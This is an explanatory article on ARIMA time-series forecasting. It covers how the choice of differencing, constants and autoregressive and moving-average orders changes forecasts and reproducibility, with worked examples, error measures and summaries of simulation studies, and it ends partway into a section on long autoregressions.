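# How the choice of ARIMA orders and seasonal terms changes forecasts, and what this means for reproducibility

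## What an ARIMA model is and what has to be chosen

An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model is a statistical model that forecasts a quantity from its own past values. These values must form a time series, which is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly retail sales, a daily share price or a country's annual exports. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised these models with a 1970 textbook, which OTexts' *Further reading* still recommends in its latest edition. ARIMA and exponential smoothing remain the two standard ways to forecast a single series.

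ARIMA is a family of models. Before estimating one, an analyst has to choose up to six whole numbers, called the orders, and for seasonal data also the length of the cycle. Two competent analysts can choose differently for the same data and so get different forecasts. How much the forecasts differ depends on what each order does.

### From lags to the full equation

Let $y_t$ be the value of the series at time $t$. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between $y_t$ and $y_{t-k}$, the value $k$ periods earlier. ARIMA models use these correlations to make forecasts. The backshift operator $B$ moves back one period, so $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and, for monthly data, $B^{12}y_t$ is the value for the same month a year earlier. Expressions in $B$ can be multiplied out as in ordinary algebra.

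A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not stationary, but one with irregular cycles can be. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the online forecasting textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, classifies Canadian lynx numbers as stationary even though they rise and fall in cycles, because nobody can predict far ahead when the next peak will come.

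For a stationary series there are two building blocks. An autoregressive model of order $p$ predicts the series from its last $p$ values:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the shock, the part of $y_t$ that the past does not predict. A moving-average model of order $q$ uses the last $q$ shocks instead:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$$

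The shocks are unobserved, so the software uses residuals in their place. A residual is the difference between an observation and the model's forecast of it one step earlier.

Most series of practical interest are not stationary, but differencing can make them so. A first difference, $(1-B)y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, replaces each value with its change from the previous one. For example, Google's share price wandered through 2015, but its daily changes look like pure noise. A seasonal difference, $(1-B^m)y_t = y_t - y_{t-m}$, subtracts the value from the same season one cycle earlier, where $m$ is the number of observations per cycle (12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly). The "integrated" in the name refers to undoing the differences to return to the original scale.

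The seasonal model adds autoregressive and moving-average terms that work at lags $m$, $2m$ and so on, and multiplies them into the ordinary ones. The whole family, ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$, then fits in one line:

$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^m)\,(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^D\,y_t = c + \theta(B)\,\Theta(B^m)\,\varepsilon_t$$

with $\phi(B) = 1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p$ and $\theta(B) = 1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q$. The capital letters are the seasonal counterparts: $\Phi$ has $P$ coefficients and $\Theta$ has $Q$. The numbers $d$ and $D$ count the ordinary and seasonal differences.

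The line is dense, so take ARIMA$(1,1,1)(1,1,1)_{12}$ without a constant. Start with this month's change from last month, and subtract the change between the same two months a year ago. Call the result $w_t$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$w_t = \phi w_{t-1} + \Phi w_{t-12} - \phi\Phi w_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Theta\varepsilon_{t-12} + \theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

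The model predicts $w$ from a fraction of last month's value and a fraction of the value a year ago, with a correction at thirteen months to avoid counting their overlap twice. It then adds a share of last month's shock, a share of the shock from a year ago, and the shock from thirteen months ago multiplied by the product of those two shares. It has only four coefficients to estimate, but it uses values of the original series from up to 26 months back.

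### Three forecasts by hand

OTexts fits an ARIMA(2,0,1) to Egypt's exports as a percentage of GDP, yearly from 1960 to 2017, using fable, a forecasting package for the statistical language R. The fitted equation is

$$y_t = 2.5623 + 1.6764\,y_{t-1} - 0.8034\,y_{t-2} - 0.6896\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A forecast is made by moving the equation forward in time, replacing observations that do not exist yet with their forecasts, setting future shocks to zero, and using residuals for past shocks. In an invented example, the last two observations are 12 and then 16, and the last residual is 2.

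- One step ahead: 2.5623 + 1.6764 × 16 − 0.8034 × 12 − 0.6896 × 2 = 18.4.
- Two steps ahead, the first forecast takes the place of the missing observation and the shock term drops out: 2.5623 + 1.6764 × 18.36 − 0.8034 × 16 = 20.5.
- Three steps ahead, both inputs are themselves forecasts: 2.5623 + 1.6764 × 20.49 − 0.8034 × 18.36 = 22.2.

With $d = 1$ the same recursion would produce forecasts of the changes, and one would add them up from the last observation.

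Even this small calculation is easy to get wrong from a printed equation. OTexts also prints the equation with coefficients rounded to two decimals, which give forecasts of 18.5, 20.8 and 22.7. The resulting error grows with the horizon, and the level at which the forecasts eventually settle rises from 20.2 to 21.3.

Differences in sign convention are a worse problem. SAS's *Notation for ARIMA Models*, from the documentation of a commercial statistics package, writes the moving-average part as $1-\theta_1B-\dots$, with minus signs, so the same fitted model would appear there with a coefficient of +0.69. Using that number in the equation above would change the first forecast to 21.1. The constant can also be misread, because fable reports $c$, here 2.56, while most other R implementations report the mean of the (differenced) series, here about 20.2. These conventions describe the same model,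 but a reader who has only a list of coefficients cannot tell which convention applies.

### The Box-Jenkins steps

Box and Jenkins proposed an iterative procedure for getting from raw data to a fitted model. It has four steps, counting data preparation separately, and each requires the analyst to make choices.

The analyst first transforms and differences the series until it looks stationary. Logarithms help when the swings grow with the level. The analyst chooses the transformation and the numbers of first and seasonal differences, $d$ and $D$, using plots, formal tests for whether a series needs differencing, or both. OTexts warns that unnecessary differencing creates autocorrelations that were not in the data, and acknowledges that "different analysts may make different choices". For example, it differences Australian corticosteroid sales in two ways. Early in the chapter, it takes logs,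 a seasonal difference and then a first difference. When it later models the same series, it stops after the seasonal difference and notes that the choice is not obvious.

The next step is identification, which means choosing $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$. The traditional tools are plots of the autocorrelations and the partial autocorrelations, which measure the link between $y_t$ and $y_{t-k}$ after removing the effect of the lags in between. A purely autoregressive series should show partial autocorrelations that stop after lag $p$, and a pure moving average should show autocorrelations that stop after lag $q$. The plots help little when both kinds of term are present. For the Egyptian exports, the last significant partial autocorrelation is at lag 4, which suggests an ARIMA(4,0,0) rather than the ARIMA(2,0,1) above, the model that fable selected automatically.

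To decide between such candidates, analysts and programs mostly use information criteria, which reward fit and charge for every parameter. Let $L$ be the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under the fitted model), $T$ the number of observations that enter it, and $K = p+q+P+Q+k+1$ the number of parameters, where $k$ is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 if not, and the final 1 is for the variance of the shocks. Then

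$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2K$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = \text{AIC} + K(\log T - 2)$$

AIC is Akaike's information criterion, AICc is AIC corrected for short series, and BIC is the Bayesian version, whose penalty per parameter rises with the length of the series. Lower values are better. With 58 observations, the Egyptian ARIMA(2,0,1) has $K=5$ and the ARIMA(4,0,0) has $K=6$. Both have an AIC of 293.1, but the smaller model has a lower AICc (294.3 against 294.7) and a lower BIC (303.4 against 305.4). Whether the models tie therefore depends on the criterion, and they are very nearly tied on AICc, which OTexts prefers.

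These scores have two limits that matter for seasonal data. First, the lecture notes *ARIMA Models* rule out AICc comparisons between models with different differencing, or between a logged and an unlogged model, because differencing and taking logs change the data on which the software computes the likelihood. The scores can therefore help choose $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$, but $d$ and $D$ must be chosen another way. Second, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) cites a result that, in long series, minimising AIC amounts to minimising the squared error of forecasts one step ahead, which does not guarantee accuracy twelve months ahead.

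The third step is estimation, in which the software searches for the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Packages use different methods and search routines, and OTexts says to expect slightly different answers from them. Estimation therefore involves a choice of software and settings, which many people make without noticing.

Last, the analyst checks the residuals. If the model has captured the pattern, they should look like white noise, with no autocorrelation. The usual formal check is the Ljung-Box test, which pools the autocorrelations over a number of lags that the analyst has to choose. If the model fails, the analyst returns to the earlier steps, and when to stop is also a judgement. For some series, no model passes every check, and the textbook's advice is then to use the best one available.

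Programs can automate the differencing and the search for orders, though the transformation and the residual checks usually stay with the analyst.

### Measuring the error

Once the outcomes are in, the forecast error is $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$, the observation minus the forecast. Over $H$ forecasts, four summaries are common:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum|e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum e_t^2}$$

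$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum\left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right| \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The first two, mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error, are in the units of the data. MAPE is a percentage. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the MAE by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data, which is the data used to fit the model. For a non-seasonal series, the naive forecast repeats the last value ($m=1$ in the formula). For monthly data, it usually repeats the value from the same month of the previous year ($m=12$).

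In the same invented example, the three outcomes are 20.4, 19.5 and 18.2, and the series moved by 2.0 a year on average over the training data. Forecast A, worked out above, is 18.4, 20.5 and 22.2. Forecast B, from a rival model, is 17.9, 17.0 and 20.7.

| | Errors | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2.0, −1.0, −4.0 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 12.3% | 1.17 |
| Forecast B | 2.5, 2.5, −2.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

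A wins on three measures but loses on RMSE, because squaring gives extra weight to its one large error. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that squared errors favour forecasts of the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute errors favour the median. Because the ranking can depend on the measure, a paper that names a winner without naming the measure leaves out part of the result.

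MAPE is infinite or undefined when the series contains a zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, give monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of an industrial lubricant as ordinary series where this happens, and propose MASE as the replacement. MASE divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the naive forecast's error in the training data, so a value above 1 does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better over the forecast period. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) points out that the seasonal naive forecast has its own MASE on the held-out data, which need not equal 1. MASE also depends on the naive forecast's lag $m$, so a value scaled by the error of repeating last month's figure is not comparable with one scaled by the error of repeating last year's.

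### Reproducibility and replicability

Different fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" in different and sometimes opposite ways. In forecasting, *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research* (Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015) calls results reproducible if independent researchers get the same numbers from the same data with the same methods. It calls findings replicable if the same methods lead to the same qualitative conclusion on different data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes a similar distinction, and specifies that reproduction also requires the same code and conditions of analysis. An ARIMA forecast is therefore reproducible if others can recover it by following the documented procedure. A conclusion, such as that seasonal differencing improved accuracy, is replicable if others reach it again when they apply the same method to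 different data.

Boylan and colleagues also had two teams try to reproduce a prize-winning 2003 paper on seasonal forecasting. The paper used exponential smoothing, but the difficulties also apply to ARIMA. After several rounds and some correspondence with the original authors, the teams' results roughly matched each other but never matched the paper's. The problems were of three kinds.

The first choice is which data to use. One team could not work out which 55 series from a public collection the paper had used, and had to ask.

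The teams also used different software. One worked in MATLAB and the other in Excel, whose optimiser in one case stopped at a solution that was not the best. In the end, 23 of the 60 error figures still differed between the teams, by 0.5% to 5%. When both teams used identical parameters, their results agreed exactly. Boylan and colleagues therefore distinguish exact reproducibility from approximate reproducibility, where the results agree to within a stated percentage.

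The third category is analytical decisions. The paper had not specified how to start the smoothing or whether to update the forecasts as each new observation arrived, and the teams had at first chosen their smoothing methods by different error measures, one in-sample and one out-of-sample. In ARIMA work, these decisions include the orders, the transformation and the constant. A forecaster who records "ARIMA(2,0,1) with a constant" has made the decision reproducible, whether or not it was a good one. If the forecaster records only "an ARIMA model", a colleague with the same Egyptian data could reasonably fit an ARIMA(4,0,0) instead. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* uses the term "robustness" for a separate matter, whether the conclusion holds when the same question is studied with the same data but a different analysis.

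## How differencing and the constant set the long-run forecast

The number of differences $d$ and whether the model has a constant matter most for a forecast many steps ahead, because together they determine the forecasts' long-run shape. The autoregressive and moving-average terms affect the path the forecasts take before they reach that shape. *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, a post by Rob Hyndman copied on R-bloggers, lists the six possible shapes. The last column below adds how the standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the horizon $h$.

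| $d$ | Constant | Long-run forecast | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | zero | levels off |
| 0 | yes | the mean of the series | levels off |
| 1 | no | a flat line, at a level set by the last observations | like $\sqrt{h}$ |
| 1 | yes (drift) | a straight line, with the average past change as its slope | like $\sqrt{h}$ |
| 2 | no | a straight line, with a slope set by the last observations | like $h^{1.5}$ |
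| 2 | yes | a parabola | like $h^{1.5}$ |

In a seasonal model, $d+D$ takes the place of $d$.

The shapes follow from the way software computes a forecast, by running the equation forward with future shocks set to zero. Once the horizon passes $q$, no past shocks remain in the equation and the forecasts obey $\phi(B)(1-B)^d\hat y = c$. The solution is a set of terms that shrink towards zero plus a polynomial in $h$:

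$$\hat y_{T+h} = (\text{fading terms}) + b_0 + b_1h + \dots + b_{d-1}h^{d-1} + b_dh^d$$

The last term appears only if the model has a constant. Its coefficient $b_d$ comes from $c$, which the software estimates from the whole series, while the latest observations determine the lower coefficients. The straight line in the table for $d=1$ with drift therefore has a slope averaged over the full history, which barely changes when a new observation arrives. The slope for $d=2$ depends on recent observations, so one odd data point can tilt the line.

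The flat line can lie above or below the last observation. Lecture notes from the University of Leicester work through an ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant, whose forecasts tend to $(y_T-\phi y_{T-1})/(1-\phi)$. If the last two values are 119 and 120 and $\phi$ is 0.5, the forecasts level off at 121, because they rise by half of the latest increase, then by half of that, and so on.

### The same series under different models

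Suppose a series has a mean of 100 and its last value is 120. SMU's *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* derives the formulas for the simplest candidates. An AR(1), which is an ARIMA(1,0,0), forecasts

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \mu + \phi^h(y_T-\mu)$$

so with $\phi=0.95$ the gap of 20 between the last value and the mean closes by 5% per step. A random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0), repeats the last value. With drift, it adds the average past change at every step, here 0.5. The last two rows use $d=2$ and assume that the most recent change was also 0.5.

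| Model | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 24 | Error at step 24, relative to step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), $\phi=0.95$ | 119.0 | 110.8 | 105.8 | 3.06 |
| Random walk | 120 | 120 | 120 | 4.90 |
| Random walk, drift 0.5 | 120.5 | 126 | 132 | 4.90 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 120.5 | 126 | 132 | 70 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0), constant 0.1 | 120.6 | 133.8 | 162 | 70 |

At one step, all five forecasts lie within 1.6 of each other. At 24 steps they range from 105.8 to 162.

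The last column uses a formula from Hitchcock's *STAT 520*, which gives the variance of the $h$-step forecast error as $\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shocks and $\psi_j$ is the effect that a shock still has $j$ steps later. In the AR(1), $\psi_j = 0.95^j$, so shocks fade and the sum converges. The standard deviation of the error therefore never exceeds $3.20\sigma$, which is the standard deviation of the series around its mean. In a random walk shocks never fade, so every $\psi_j$ is 1 and the standard deviation at 24 steps is $\sqrt{24}\,\sigma = 4.90\sigma$. With two differences a shock changes the slope, so $\psi_j = j+1$, and the 24 squares add up to 4,900, which gives a standard deviation of $70\sigma$. Moving-average terms usually slow this growth a good deal, but they don't stop it.

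If $\sigma$ is 4, the 95% prediction interval at step 24 runs from 82 to 130 for the AR(1) and from 82 to 158 for the random walk. The lower limits are the same, but the upper limits differ by 28.

These intervals are also too narrow. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) points out that the standard method typically allows only for future random shocks, and leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients and in choices such as $d$. For example, the estimated drift is the average past change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them. With 50 observations its standard error is $\sigma/7$, and the error accumulates at every step of the forecast. By step 24 it contributes a standard error of $3.43\sigma$, which raises the total from $4.90\sigma$ to $5.98\sigma$. An analyst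 who starts the series at a different date will also get a different slope.

Programs differ on when to keep the constant. Oracle's *ARIMA Constants*, in the Predictor documentation, describes an automatic setting that drops the constant whenever the model includes any differencing. R's forecast package, according to its guide on R-universe, allows a constant whenever $d+D$ is below 2. For the same orders, one program may therefore produce a flat forecast and the other a rising one. Both rules exclude parabolic forecasts, as do Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, and most forecasters, because few real series accelerate for long.

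In another of Nau's examples, one series supports more than one value of $d$. After one difference, the autocorrelations suggest an ARIMA(1,1,0) or (2,1,0) with a constant, whose long-run forecast is a line with the historical slope. After two, they suggest an ARIMA(0,2,1), whose long-run forecast is a line with the recent slope. An ARIMA(1,1,2) without a constant fits best by a small margin, and its forecast gradually levels off to a flat line.

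### Why short series leave the number of differences open

Analysts usually choose $d$ by testing for a unit root, the property that shocks never fade. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test regresses each change in the series on the previous level, along with some lagged changes to absorb autocorrelation. The coefficient on the level is negative if the series is stationary, because high levels tend to precede falls, and zero if there is a unit root. The null hypothesis is that there is a unit root, so the analyst differences the series unless the test rejects that hypothesis. The Kwiatkowski-Phillips-Schmidt-Shin (KPSS) test instead takes stationarity as its null hypothesis, and rejects it when the running total of deviations from the mean moves too far from zero.

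With only 50 observations, neither test can reliably distinguish a series like the one above from a random walk. When $\phi$ is 0.95, half of a shock still remains after 13 periods, so the sample contains only a few slow returns to the mean, and a random walk can easily produce something similar by chance. The standard error of the estimated $\phi$ is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)/T}$, or 0.044 for 50 observations. A $\phi$ of 0.95 is therefore little more than one standard error below 1, while the ADF test requires a gap of nearly three to reject a unit root. By this rough estimate, a typical sample would need around 300 observations, or 25 years of monthly data, to reach that threshold.

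With so little evidence, the decision depends on the test's null hypothesis, so an analyst who uses ADF will usually difference the short series, while one who uses KPSS may well not. The forecast package's developers chose KPSS because they think tests with a unit-root null bias the choice towards too many differences. However, *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 1999) cites work by Caner and Kilian showing that tests like KPSS have large size distortions in finite samples, meaning that their true rate of false rejections is far from the stated one, and that conventional corrections do not fix this.

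In *Model Misspecification in Time Series Analysis*, Davies (1977) expected analysts to pick the wrong orders "fairly frequently" for series of 50 to 100 observations, the length he found common in Box-Jenkins work.

### The costs of too few and too many differences

If a process needs $d$ differences and the analyst applies too few, $d'$, Davies shows that the fitted model's errors still need $d-d'$ differences to become stationary, so they wander instead of cancelling out. For example, if the series at 120 is really a random walk with $\sigma=4$ and the analyst uses the AR(1) with mean 100, the forecast at step 24 is on average 14.2 too low, because it moves back towards a mean that the series does not have. The 95% interval from 82 to 130 contains the outcome only about two-thirds of the time.

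Now suppose that the AR(1) is right and the analyst uses the random walk. The ratio of the random walk's mean squared error to that of the correct model works out as

$$\frac{\text{MSE(random walk)}}{\text{MSE(AR(1))}} = \frac{2}{1+\phi^h}$$

when the coefficients are known. For $\phi=0.95$ this is 1.03 at one step, 1.30 at twelve and 1.55 at 24, and it approaches 2. The random walk carries today's deviation from the mean forward for ever, so in the long run its error contains two independent deviations instead of one. Its interval at step 24 is also about 30% too wide. A loss of 3% at one step explains why in-sample fit says so little about $d$, since the one-step errors of the two models are almost the same size.

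Differencing pure noise doubles its variance and creates a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5. Nau therefore advises against differencing a series again once its lag-1 autocorrelation is zero or negative, and treats a near-unit root in the moving-average part of the model as a sign of one difference too many. Such a root partly corrects the error by nearly cancelling the extra difference. Similarly, an autoregressive coefficient near 1 can stand in for a missing difference. Both adjustments work well over a few steps but do not restore the right long-run shape.

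Forecasters disagree about whether it is worse to difference a series too much or too little. The forecast package's developers prefer as few differences as possible, citing Smith and Yadav (1994), who studied how taking a full difference harms forecasts when a series needs only a fractional one. They also note that the econometrician David Hendry took the opposite view. Allen and Fildes (2004), in *Levels, Differences and ECMs*, report that economic model builders have not agreed on the value of unit-root testing or how to do it.

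### Whether testing first improves the forecasts

A test can pick the wrong model and still improve the forecast, and forecast accuracy is what Diebold and Kilian set out to measure. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2000, simulates a series that follows a straight trend with AR(1) deviations around it:

$$y_t = a + bt + x_t, \qquad x_t = \rho x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

They set the trend and the size of the shocks to match postwar quarterly US output. The root $\rho$ was 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1, where 1 gives a random walk with drift. For each setting they simulated 20,000 series, with lengths from 25 to 1,000 observations and forecast horizons from 1 to 100 steps. They compared three strategies by mean squared error: always difference and forecast with a random walk with drift, never difference and fit an AR(1) around a trend line, or use a Dickey-Fuller test at the 5% level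 to choose between the two.

Never differencing gave poor forecasts in short samples with roots near 1, even when the model without differencing was correct. Least squares underestimates the root in short samples, and the resulting forecast error grows with the horizon. Occasionally the estimate exceeds 1, and the forecast grows without bound. With a root of 0.99, the trend-line model was more accurate than the differenced model only beyond about 600 observations, and then only slightly. Differencing protects against these estimation errors, but it makes forecasts worse when the series is long or the root is well below 1. With a root of 0.9, the differenced model's squared error was about double that of the trend-line model in long series at long horizons, as the formula above implies. With a root of 0.5, the differenced model was less accurate in every case.

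Testing first did at least as well as always differencing for almost all lengths and horizons. Against never differencing the result was mixed, and Diebold and Kilian reran the comparison with settings typical of each data frequency:

| Data | Observations | Testing first beat never differencing when |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 40–160 | the root was 0.97 or more, or was 0.9 with up to 70 observations |
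| Quarterly | 80–200 | the root was 0.97 or more |
| Monthly | 240–480 | the root was 0.99 or more |
| Daily | 360–720 | the root was 1, or was 0.99 with fewer than 600 observations |

This advice depends on the true root, which nobody knows. Diebold and Kilian argue that estimated roots for macroeconomic data usually exceed these thresholds and, if anything, are too low. They recommend testing virtually all trending macroeconomic series for a unit root.

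The recommendation rests on a narrow experiment, in which the simulated process has a single lag and the forecaster knows this. The differenced model has no moving-average term to compensate for an unnecessary difference, so the experiment is somewhat unfair to an analyst who routinely differences and then models what is left. The Dickey-Fuller test also succeeds partly because it has low power. When a short sample is inconclusive, the test defaults to differencing, which is the better choice there. Diebold and Kilian did not simulate the KPSS test, which defaults to not differencing, so their results do not directly support programs that rely on it.

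### Which modelling step matters most on real series

Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box-Jenkins Methodology*, used real data, where there was no true model to recover. In earlier comparisons, the Box-Jenkins method had been less accurate on average than single exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line at a weighted average of past values, and even less accurate than a seasonally adjusted random walk. Single exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA, so some part of the procedure for choosing the model had to be making the forecasts worse.

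To see how each modelling step affected accuracy, they varied one step at a time on the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, a 1982 forecasting contest. They used an automatic program for the modelling because it had been about as accurate as an expert on a subset of the series. They measured accuracy by MAPE on data not used for fitting.

- Seasonal adjustment. Dividing the series by seasonal indices, fitting a model to the result and multiplying the indices back in gave a small, consistent improvement over modelling the seasonality inside ARIMA. It was not statistically significant.
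- Transformation. Logarithms or powers helped very slightly, and more at longer horizons. On the raw data the gain was significant only at step 18.
- Removing the trend. A straight line fitted by regression did slightly worse than differencing at short horizons and slightly better at long ones. For most horizons the differences were not significant.
- Damping the trend. They tried four ways of making the projected trend flatten out, including one that projects no trend at all. All four beat differencing consistently, and with few exceptions they beat the straight line too.
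- Choosing $p$ and $q$. Using an AR(1), an AR(2) or an ARMA(1,1) for every seasonally adjusted series was at least as accurate as letting the program select the orders. Pure moving-average models did worse than the selected ones at short horizons and better at long ones.

Makridakis and Hibon conclude that how the mean is made stationary matters most for accuracy, and that neither studying autocorrelations nor requiring random residuals is necessary for it. Their finding about the trend is evidence against projecting it at full strength, which in ARIMA terms means using drift or a second difference. It is not evidence against $d=1$, because one of their damped methods multiplies the latest change by $\phi$, then by $\phi^2$ and so on, exactly as an ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant does. The experiment did not vary $d$ and the constant separately, so its results don't show how much of the harm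 came from each.

The evidence consists of graphs of average MAPE at each horizon, with no tables. MAPE can't be calculated when a series contains zeros, and it penalises high forecasts more than low ones. A forecast of 100 for an outcome of 50 has an error of 100%, but a forecast of 50 for an outcome of 100 has an error of 50%. For positive data, the error can't exceed 100% when the forecast is too low, but it has no limit when the forecast is too high. MAPE therefore favours lower forecasts, and a damped trend gives lower forecasts on a rising series, so some of its advantage may come from the measure.

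A few series with values near zero can also dominate an average over 1,001 series, and a method can do better on average while doing worse on most of the series. The contest required forecasts up to 18 steps ahead only for monthly data, so the results at the longest horizons cover only monthly series. Damping beat differencing in every version that Makridakis and Hibon tried, which is fairly convincing evidence that it helps, but the graphs cannot be used to predict how much it would help on a particular series.

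## When the autoregressive and moving-average orders matter

After settling the differencing and the constant, the analyst still has to choose $p$ and $q$. Quite different values can produce almost the same forecasts, because autoregressive and moving-average terms can approximate each other.

### Different orders for nearly the same process

An ARMA model is an ARIMA model without differencing. It is invertible if one can work out the past shocks from the past observations, which for a single moving-average coefficient means that it lies between −1 and 1. Dividing both sides of $\phi(B)y_t=\theta(B)\varepsilon_t$ by $\theta(B)$ then turns the model into an autoregression with infinitely many terms:

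$$y_t = \pi_1y_{t-1}+\pi_2y_{t-2}+\pi_3y_{t-3}+\dots+\varepsilon_t$$

Two models with similar $\pi$ weights give similar one-step forecasts, whatever their orders. Take

$$(1-0.8B)\,y_t=(1-0.7B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

The two brackets almost cancel, so the series has little persistence despite its autoregressive coefficient of 0.8. If both coefficients were 0.8, $y_t$ would equal $\varepsilon_t$, which is pure noise. Here the $\pi$ weights are only 0.1, 0.07, 0.049 and so on. A shock of 10 moves the next forecast by 10 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1.0, and the two after that by 0.8 and 0.64. Forecasting the series mean every time would give an expected squared error only 2.8% above the minimum one step ahead, and the gap shrinks at longer horizons.

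Near-cancelling coefficients are hard to estimate. With 100 observations, the usual large-sample formula gives the coefficient of 0.8 a standard error of about 0.26, compared with 0.06 in a plain AR(1) with the same coefficient. The data show fairly clearly that the two coefficients differ by about 0.1, but give little information about their individual values. Two analysts can therefore report very different coefficients and nearly identical forecasts. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. McLeod (2016), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Nonsingular Fisher Information Matrix in ARMA Models*, proves that this matrix is singular exactly when the two polynomials share a root, which is the limiting case of near-cancellation. No amount of data can then determine the coefficients. For this reason, Davies repeats a recommendation by Granger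 and Newbold to try an extra autoregressive term and an extra moving-average term in separate models, because adding both at once to a model that is already adequate makes the estimates meaningless.

Davies also gives a real example, using two models that Saboia (1977) fitted to Norwegian female births from 1919 to 1974. The first autoregressive coefficient is 0.91 in the ARIMA(4,1,1) model and 1.40 in the ARIMA(3,1,2) model. In the infinite autoregressive form, however, the models' weights on the last four yearly changes are closer: −0.02, 0.26, 0.08 and −0.08 in the first, and 0.04, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.01 in the second. Saboia could not distinguish the two models by forecast accuracy.

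### Three sources of forecast error

Analysts and programs often pick the wrong orders from short series, so it helps to know how much of the forecast error comes from that mistake. Davies and Newbold (1980), in *Forecasting with Misspecified Models*, derived the cost of a wrong model in expected squared error. González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?*, build on that result and split the squared error of a forecast into three parts:

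$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat y^{\,\text{wrong}}-\hat y^{\,\text{true}})^2\big]}_{\text{wrong form}} + \text{estimation}$$

The unavoidable part of the forecast error comes from future shocks, and is the error left in a forecast made with the true model and its true coefficients. The second part is the average squared gap between that forecast and the one from the wrong model with its best coefficients. These two parts add together because the gap depends only on past shocks. The remainder comes from estimating the coefficients from $n$ observations.

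A wrong model has no true coefficients, so the best ones have to be defined. González Sopeña and colleagues use the values that minimise the squared error of forecasts one step ahead, which are also the values the software would estimate from an extremely long series. These values may not be best at longer horizons.

Estimating each coefficient adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$ to the one-step mean squared forecast error, or 1% of the unavoidable error when $n$ is 100. *Prediction of long memory processes on same-realisation* (2007) finds an estimation error of about $k/n$ for an autoregression with $k$ terms, even on long-memory series, whose autocorrelations fade very slowly.

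### Replacing an ARMA(1,1) with a simpler model

In their first simulation, González Sopeña and colleagues take an ARMA(1,1) with $\phi=0.8$ and $\theta=-0.3$ as the true process, and ask what happens to an analyst who fits an AR(1) or an MA(1) instead. They find the best coefficients of each wrong model by fitting it to a million simulated observations. Then, for each series length and horizon, they simulate 5,000 series and forecast each one with the true and the wrong model, using both ideal and estimated coefficients. Comparing the average squared errors separates the three parts. With 100 observations and one step ahead, the additions to the unavoidable error are:

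| Fitted model | Wrong form | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), the true model | 0 | 1.74% |
| AR(1) | 3.06% | 1.07% |
| MA(1) | 25.38% | 1.03% |

With 1,000 observations, the error from estimating the parameters nearly disappears in all three models, but the error from using the wrong form stays about the same. More data therefore does not make up for the MA(1)'s wrong form.

These figures contain some simulation noise. An exact calculation gives a loss of accuracy from using the wrong form of 3.7% for the AR(1) and 24.9% for the MA(1). On that basis, the AR(1), which has one fewer coefficient to estimate, would forecast better than the true model only in series of fewer than about 30 observations.

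The same calculation at other horizons gives these costs:

| Steps ahead | AR(1) | MA(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An MA(1) model includes only one past shock, so it forecasts the mean from the second step onwards, while the true process still has considerable predictable movement. In the simulation, the MA(1) does worst two steps ahead. By step 12 the true model's forecast is also very close to the mean, so the choice of orders hardly matters.

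### Long autoregressions as a substitute

Maurice Kendall suggested in 1971 that analysts could skip the search for orders and fit a fairly long autoregression, since every invertible ARMA model has an infinite autoregressive form. Box and Jenkins objected that estimating so many coefficients would make the forecasts noisy.

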